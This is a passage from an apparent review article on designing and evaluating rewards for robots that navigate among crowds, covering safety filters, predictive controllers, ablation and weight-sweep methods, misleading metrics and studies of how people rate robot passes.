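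A moving person can leave the filter with no permitted action. If someone walks straight at the robot at 1.4 m/s and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, the gap closes at 0.4 m/s even when the robot retreats at full speed. Once the clearance drops below about 0.5 m, the rule above forbids every available velocity. *Can I join you?* (2026) applies such a filter to humanoid robots joining a group. It treats the barrier rules as hard constraints but describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

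The rule also depends on predicting how people will move. Wang and colleagues represent the uncertainty in these predictions with several possible motions per person, each with normally distributed errors. For each motion, they require the rule to hold on average over the worst share β of outcomes. The expected margin must be at least 1.75 standard deviations when β is 10%, but only 0.80 when β is 50%. A small β can make the robot overcautious or leave no action that satisfies the rule, so their policy learns to choose β and an extra safety margin along with each proposed action. Training signals pass back through the filter to the policy. Wang and colleagues report the strongest overall safety and generalisation among the methods they compared, but the guarantee still depends on the motion model being right.

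### A predictive controller under a learned policy

A model-predictive controller plans a short trajectory that obeys a set of constraints, carries out the first part and then plans again. Wen, Dong and Chen (2024), in *Collision-Free Robot Navigation in Crowded Environments*, put one underneath a learned policy:

1. A program uses the robot's laser scan to draw a convex polygon that contains no obstacles.
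2. The policy picks two points inside the polygon, one for the end of the next control period and one for the end of the planning horizon.
3. The controller finds a smooth trajectory that passes near both points, stays inside the polygon and respects the robot's physical limits.

Although the controller enforces avoidance, the reward still contains a collision penalty and an exponential distance penalty,

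r × e^(−w × d),

where r is negative, w is positive and d is the shortest distance in the scan. It applies up to 2 m. A likely reason for keeping it is that the polygon shows where there is free space now, and an obstacle can move into that space before the robot leaves it. The penalty encourages the policy to keep away from obstacles that the controller treats as harmless until they cross the polygon's edge.

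In a 10 m square, the system succeeded in 87.1% of 1,000 tests with 10 moving obstacles, 78.1% with 20 and 68.5% with 30. A conventional planner, Timed Elastic Band, succeeded in 77.1%, 65.2% and 57.8%. The learned system did clearly better, but nearly a third of its runs failed in the densest setting, so the controller's hard constraints did not reliably prevent failure. Even with ten static obstacles and no moving ones, an earlier version of the policy failed in 10.8% of tests. Wen and colleagues did not test a version without the distance penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

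### Learning caution behind a filter

Suppose the policy proposes driving straight at someone and the filter turns the robot aside. The learning program records the proposed action with the harmless result, so training does not discourage that action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that such an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

Adding the filter only after training can instead cause chattering, a jerky back-and-forth that occurs when the policy keeps choosing actions that would cross a boundary and the filter keeps blocking them. In the team's drone experiments, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was switched on.

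Their remedy is to train with the filter and charge the agent for each correction:

reward = task reward − w × |proposed action − corrected action|².

If the policy proposes driving a robot at 1 m/s towards someone standing 0.4 m away, the barrier rule cuts the speed to 0.32 m/s. With w at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.68² = 0.046. For a proposed speed of 0.4 m/s, it would be below 0.001. The agent thus learns how unsafe its proposal was without hitting anyone. A fixed penalty for every correction would not distinguish the two proposals, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared version. They found that training with the filter removed violations during training, improved final performance and reduced chattering. However, w is still a penalty weight, and the trained policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

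Wen and colleagues use a similar penalty for the gap between the policy's two points and the controller's trajectory. They tested it at three crowd sizes, with and without a second penalty for abrupt changes in the chosen points. The gap penalty raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points. This consistency is encouraging, although the penalty also discourages points that are safe but too far away to reach, so it does not teach only caution.

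*FAITH* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts no safety term in the task reward. Its policy trains with the filter on and adapts to the interventions because they affect how well it does the task. This avoids a conflict between safety and return, and is reasonable if the filter will always be on. If the filter might fail, or if the policy will run on a robot without one, penalizing corrections is safer.

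### Matching the tool to the requirement

A separation penalty or a constrained cost is well suited to comfort, because discomfort varies by degree and an occasional close pass is tolerable. A constraint is worth the added complexity when someone can state how much discomfort is acceptable, such as one second per crossing. A filter that only prevents contact does little for comfort. For example, the barrier rule above lets a robot approach a person until they almost touch, so a designer who relies on it should widen R or keep a comfort cost in the reward.

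A constraint on the collision rate expresses the requirement directly, but it is hard to train on because collisions are rare. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 crossings and each round of training contains 500, a policy exactly at the limit has no collisions in about 61% of rounds. The multiplier falls in those rounds and jumps in the others. Limiting a more frequent warning sign, as Yao and colleagues do with intrusions, gives a steadier signal. The designer then has to measure the collision rate separately and tighten the intrusion limit until the rate is acceptable.

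Enforcing a hard limit requires a filter or a controller, and a rule that the robot can follow whatever people do. Such a rule could require the robot to be stationary before anyone can reach it, rather than forbid all contact, since a person can walk into a stationary robot. The robot can follow this rule if its sensors work and people's speed has a known maximum. For example, a robot that takes 1 s to brake evenly from 1 m/s travels 0.5 m while a person approaching at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 m, so it has to start braking with at least 1.9 m of clearance. In a dense crowd, the robot would rarely reach full speed.

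## Testing whether the reward produced the behaviour that was wanted

Many comparisons so far have changed a penalty's size, shape and reach together, or trained only one policy for each reward. Even if the robot behaved better, these tests could not show why. A designer can avoid this by choosing how to measure behaviour before training and then changing one thing at a time. An outside reviewer can ask for the same evidence.

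### Fixing the objective before training

For the hospital robot in the previous section, the objective might be to reach the goal without a collision in at least 98% of crossings, spend at most one second per crossing within 0.45 m of anybody, and otherwise be as fast as possible. These targets are defined independently of the reward function, so measuring the robot against them tests whether the reward works.

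The designer should report both the shaped return and measures of the true objective, such as the collision rate. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective. Only three reported the return. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether frequent crashes come from a faulty reward or from incomplete learning. If the return and the collision rate both rise during training, the reward is probably at fault. If the return stays well below what a simple planner earns under the same reward, the learning is probably incomplete.

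Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, set out eight principles that help in writing the objective:

- safety: do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings;
- comfort: do not cause annoyance or stress;
- legibility: move so that people can tell where the robot is going;
- politeness: be considerate, for example by not cutting people off;
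- social competency: follow local norms, such as which side to pass on;
- understanding other agents: predict what people will do and accommodate it;
- proactivity: take the initiative when two parties block each other;
- contextual appropriateness: behave in a way that suits the place and the task.

Context determines how much each of the other seven matters. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug may be less polite than one delivering mail. A separation penalty covers only part of safety and part of comfort, so a robot can incur little penalty and still cut people off or confuse them.

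Francis and colleagues also recommend a set of metrics that includes the time the robot spends stalled and the time other people take to reach their goals, which would expose a robot that pushes through a crowd. They ask researchers to state the threshold behind each metric and to report its distribution as well as its average. They caution against using a step-by-step score as a reward, because its sum over an episode usually does not reflect how well the robot did the task.

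### Changing one term and repeating the training

In an ablation, the researcher removes one reward term and retrains the robot, keeping everything else the same, including the network, the training time and the test scenarios. The robot should also keep any input connected with that term. In Malmir and colleagues' test of time to collision, it did not.

A new penalty term also needs a control of equal strength, which researchers can create by scaling up the old penalty until it subtracts as much reward per episode, on average, as the new one. If the new term still does better, the benefit does not come simply from penalising the robot more.

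Each version then needs several training runs. A success rate of 90% measured over 500 episodes has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and 5,000 episodes reduce it to 0.4. More episodes do not reduce the variation between training runs, which in Soualhi and colleagues' comparison usually had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 points. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points. With five runs per reward, the standard error falls to 1.9, so a difference of 4 points is about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish from chance.

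Papers do not always make clear whether the variation they report comes from different test scenarios or from repeated training. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* averages its results over ten random seeds, but each seed selects a different set of 500 test scenarios. The results are therefore precise for the trained policies but provide little evidence about what retraining would produce.

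### Sweeping the weight

Comparing two rewards at only one penalty weight each can favour the wrong one. Suppose reward A gives an average closest distance of 0.50 m and a crossing time of 12 s, while reward B gives 0.60 m and 13 s. B keeps the robot farther from people, but if doubling the penalty weight in A gives 0.65 m at 13 s, A is the better reward for a robot that is allowed 13 s to cross.

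The designer should train agents with each reward at several penalty weights, for example zero, a quarter, half, one, two and four times the intended value, and plot distance from people against travel time. One reward is better than another if it keeps the robot further from people for the same travel time, over the range of travel times that matters. The designer should choose the final weight on one set of scenarios and report results on another, because the best of several settings will have scored well partly by luck.

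Testing six weights with five training runs each takes 30 runs per reward. That used to be a serious obstacle, but fast simulators have shortened training. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, so 30 runs would take under 30 hours.

### Crowds the robot has not met

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* adds a penalty for abrupt changes in curvature to SARL's reward and tests every policy in a sparse crowd of 5 people and a dense one of 20. The table gives success rates.

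| Training crowd | Reward | Tested with 5 people | Tested with 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | SARL's | 92.9% | 68.0% |
| 5 people | with curvature penalty | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 20 people | SARL's | 96.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 people | with curvature penalty | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| none (ORCA) | none | 95.7% | 74.4% |

In the dense crowd, the choice of training crowd changed the result by about 19 points, and the choice of reward changed it by about 3. Both policies trained with 5 people did worse there than ORCA, which requires no training. Testing only at the training density would not have revealed this.

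The behaviour of the simulated people should vary too. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes how Sen and colleagues varied the radius, speed and time horizon of simulated people who follow ORCA, so that some keep more room, walk faster or react earlier. The survey notes that such variation helps only to the extent that it covers what real people do. An evaluator should therefore reserve some kinds of behaviour for testing. For example, *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* reports that a policy collided often among more realistic simulated people when it received each person's unpredictability score as an input but its reward was unchanged. Adding the score to the reward as well removed the problem.

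The layout can also let a robot avoid the task by driving around the outside of the crowd, where it keeps a large clearance without learning to pass anyone. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* rules out that route in one test by treating any exit from the permitted area as a collision.

### How metrics mislead

Averaging the closest distance to people over successful episodes alone can make the worse robot look safer. Suppose two robots each attempt 100 crossings, 80 easy and 20 hard, and each has a closest distance of 0.6 m in every easy crossing. Robot A completes the hard crossings with a closest distance of 0.2 m, while robot B hits someone in every one. Over successful crossings, the average closest distance is 0.52 m for A and 0.60 m for B. If each collision counts as zero, B's average falls to 0.48 m. Comparing only the crossings that both robots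 completed also removes B's false advantage.

The average passing distance can hide rare close passes even when every episode succeeds. A robot that passes 100 people at 0.50 m has an average of 0.50 m. Another that passes 90 people at 0.56 m and ten at 0.05 m has an average of 0.51 m, although it nearly touches one person in ten. The fifth percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of passes fall, is 0.50 m for the first robot and 0.05 m for the second.

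A metric that uses the same threshold as the reward mainly shows whether training worked. If the penalty applies only below 0.2 m, a robot may pass ten people at 0.21 m for a second each. Its discomfort time is zero with a limit of 0.2 m and 10 s with a limit of 0.45 m. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* guards against this by penalising clearances below 0.2 m and counting discomfort below 0.5 m. The same problem can arise when the reward and the metric both target a behaviour instead of a distance. Vaglio and colleagues reward their robot for stopping when somebody is close, and introduce a Yielding Score that measures how well it does so. A high score shows that the robot learned to yield, but not that people want it to yield in those situations.

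Simulated people who step aside can make an unsafe robot look safe. A useful control is a robot that drives straight to its goal and ignores everyone. If it meets three people on a collision course and each steps aside 95% of the time, it succeeds in 86% of crossings, so a trained policy that scores 90% in the same crowd is only slightly better. If people step aside only half the time, the control succeeds in 12.5% of crossings, and a score of 90% is much stronger evidence that the policy has learned to avoid people.

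### The trajectory-based criticism

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach*, from December 2025, argues that researchers rarely say which metrics matter most, which makes it hard to compare a method that has a high success rate with one that produces smooth paths. It also argues that researchers seldom measure smoothness, although jerky movement makes a robot harder to anticipate.

To answer the first complaint, the paper combines five scores between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.40 for safety, 0.25 for success, 0.15 for comfort, 0.12 for path quality and 0.08 for efficiency. It measures smoothness by taking the robot's positions three at a time and finding the curvature (one divided by the radius) of the circle through them. If the curvature changes by more than a set amount from one group of three to the next, that point counts as a break in the path. The new penalty applies when the change exceeds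 about 0.7 per metre, such as when a robot goes from a straight line into a circle of 1 m radius.

For policies trained and tested in the dense crowd, the penalty cut violations of the safety distance from 2.8% to 0.8% of the path. This was expected because the reward now discouraged them. The side effects are better evidence that the penalty helped, as collisions fell from 12.9% to 9.8% and average time fell from 17.2 s to 13.4 s.

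The combined score rose from 0.547 to 0.681, but the size of this increase depends heavily on the collision threshold in the safety score. The safety score is 1 ÷ (1 + (c/0.1)⁴), where c is the collision rate and 0.1 is the threshold. It changes fastest around 10%, close to the collision rates of these two policies, and so accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.13 improvement. With the stricter threshold of 0.05 that the team uses for sparse crowds, the total improvement would be only about 0.05.

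The comfort score shows why the separate scores must accompany the total. It fell from 0.640 to 0.606, mainly because the discomfort rate rose from 7.6% to 9.0%. If that rate is a share of time, as in SARL's tests, the robot spent slightly less time close to people per crossing, about 1.2 s instead of 1.3 s, because it arrived sooner. Whether comfort got worse depends on whether people mind the share of the crossing that the robot spends close to them or the number of seconds, which cannot be determined in simulation.

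### What people report

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, come closest to testing a shaped reward on people. Their reward uses a discomfort field that psychologists fitted to behavioural experiments. The field is stronger in front of a person than behind and falls with the square of the distance. Each step of 0.45 m costs the agent 1 point, progress earns up to 1 point, and discomfort costs up to 0.5 points per person. (The paper prints the discomfort term with a plus sign, which would reward intrusion, so this is probably a misprint.)

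Kou and colleagues had thirty people wear virtual-reality headsets and stand still while an agent walked past them in 50 scenarios, each run with three methods. The participants rated the trained agent 4.21 out of 5 for comfort, 1.12 points above the better of the two rule-based methods. This is good evidence that a reward based on human data can produce behaviour people find comfortable, at least in virtual reality. The study did not test an agent trained with a plain separation penalty, so it does not show that this reward works better than one. The researchers also smoothed the agent's jagged paths after planning, which may have raised the ratings.

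Smoothness seems to matter. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people walk past a physical robot in a corridor, for a total of 480 passes. The robot had no learned policy. It followed a social force model in some trials and a version of that model based on time to collision in others, and in the rest a hidden operator steered it at a fixed speed. Each person rated every pass from 1 to 5.

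The time-to-collision version had a median comfort rating of 4, against 3 for the plain model. It also kept further away, at 0.99 m instead of 0.73 m, so distance may explain part of the gain. At 1.4 m/s, the operator kept about the same distance as the time-to-collision version and left less time to collision, yet people rated the operator's passes as more comfortable and smoother. The difference in comfort was only borderline significant, and Jafari and colleagues could not say which features of the movement made it feel smooth. Still, a reward based on clearance alone probably leaves out things that people notice.

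Ratings can also show which metrics to trust. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected scores from 22 people for 4,402 robot trajectories, most of them simulated and all shown from above. They trained a network called SN26 to predict the scores and compared it with common metrics on trajectories not used in its training. The table gives rank correlations with people's scores, where 1 means that a metric orders the trajectories exactly as people do, −1 means exactly the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

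| Metric | Rank correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|
| SN26, the learned metric | 0.68 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of someone | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m of someone | −0.25 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.31 |
| Path efficiency | 0.05 |
| Total change of heading | 0.04 |

The learned metric performs far better than any hand-made one. Minimum distance has a rank correlation of 0.40 but a linear correlation of only 0.01, probably because an extra half metre matters a great deal near a person and hardly at all across the room. This supports penalties that level off with distance.

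Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Metrics vs Surveys*, in which 70 people rated animations of 24 runs by a physical robot under hand-designed planners. Minimum distance and time in people's intimate space tracked several of the ratings, but the metrics captured smoothness poorly. The team also searched 2,047 combinations of metrics for the one that grouped the runs most nearly as people did. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, the best one may not do as well on new data. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* does not compare its curvature measure with ratings, so it is unclear whether the measure matches the smoothness that people perceive.

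In *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), 50 people recruited online compared pairs of videos. For perceived safety, 91.8% of their answers favoured robots trained in crowds with a realistic mix of pedestrians, including children, over robots trained in an earlier type of generated crowd. The study changed the training crowd but kept the reward the same, and participants saw the robots only on video.

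*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from "social preferences" that a program generates by rule, without human judgement. The program compares two stretches of movement and ranks the one without a collision higher or, if that does not decide it, the one with more progress. Time in people's danger zones shifts the strength of the preference by less than 0.1, which is never enough to reverse it. Between two collision-free stretches, the one where the robot gains slightly more ground by staying close to people therefore always ranks higher. The team tested the method on a physical TurtleBot 4.

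Physical trials also expose problems that simulators leave out. Vaglio and colleagues ran their policy on a TurtleBot 4 among people indoors without retraining it. They note that a laser scanner at ankle height detects shins but misses shoes, which extend 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle, so a robot that keeps 0.2 m from what its scanner detects could run over somebody's toes. Francis and colleagues also relay reports of robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep out of the way.

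None of these studies had people rate the same physical robot after training with two different separation penalties. The evidence for that comparison comes from simulation. Kabir and Mysorewala reviewed over 100 systems and likewise found that technical evaluation outweighs evaluation with people. Jafari and colleagues' design could fill this gap. With 32 people and five passes per person for each of two rewards, in random order, it would take 320 passes.

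### A checklist for reading a reward section

Questions 1 to 4 adapt the remaining checks of Knox and colleagues. A bad answer to one of them is a warning and does not prove that the reward is faulty.

1. Is the problem fully specified? The paper should give the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten driving papers did so. For a crowd robot, it should also say how it measures distance and whether it multiplies penalties by the step length.
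2. Is a term missing? The robot is indifferent to anything its reward omits, such as jerky movement or the time other people lose.
3. Do two terms pay for the same thing? A progress reward, a charge per step and a discount all encourage speed, and their combined effect may be stronger than the designer intended.
4. How did the team choose the weights? Weights found by trial and error may not carry over to other settings, and in comparisons they favour the algorithm used to find them. Tuning is reasonable for a declared shaping term, or when the robot's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task requires.
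5. Does the paper state the true objective apart from the shaping, and report results for both?
6. Did the team change one term at a time, with the same inputs and a control of equal strength?
7. How many times did it train each version, and do the error bars cover training runs or only test episodes?
8. Did it try several weights for every reward, including the baseline?
9. Did it test in denser crowds, and among people who behave differently from those in training?
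10. Do the distance figures include failed episodes, show the closest passes and use a threshold other than the reward's?
11. Did anyone ask people, and did those people meet a robot, wear a headset or watch a video?
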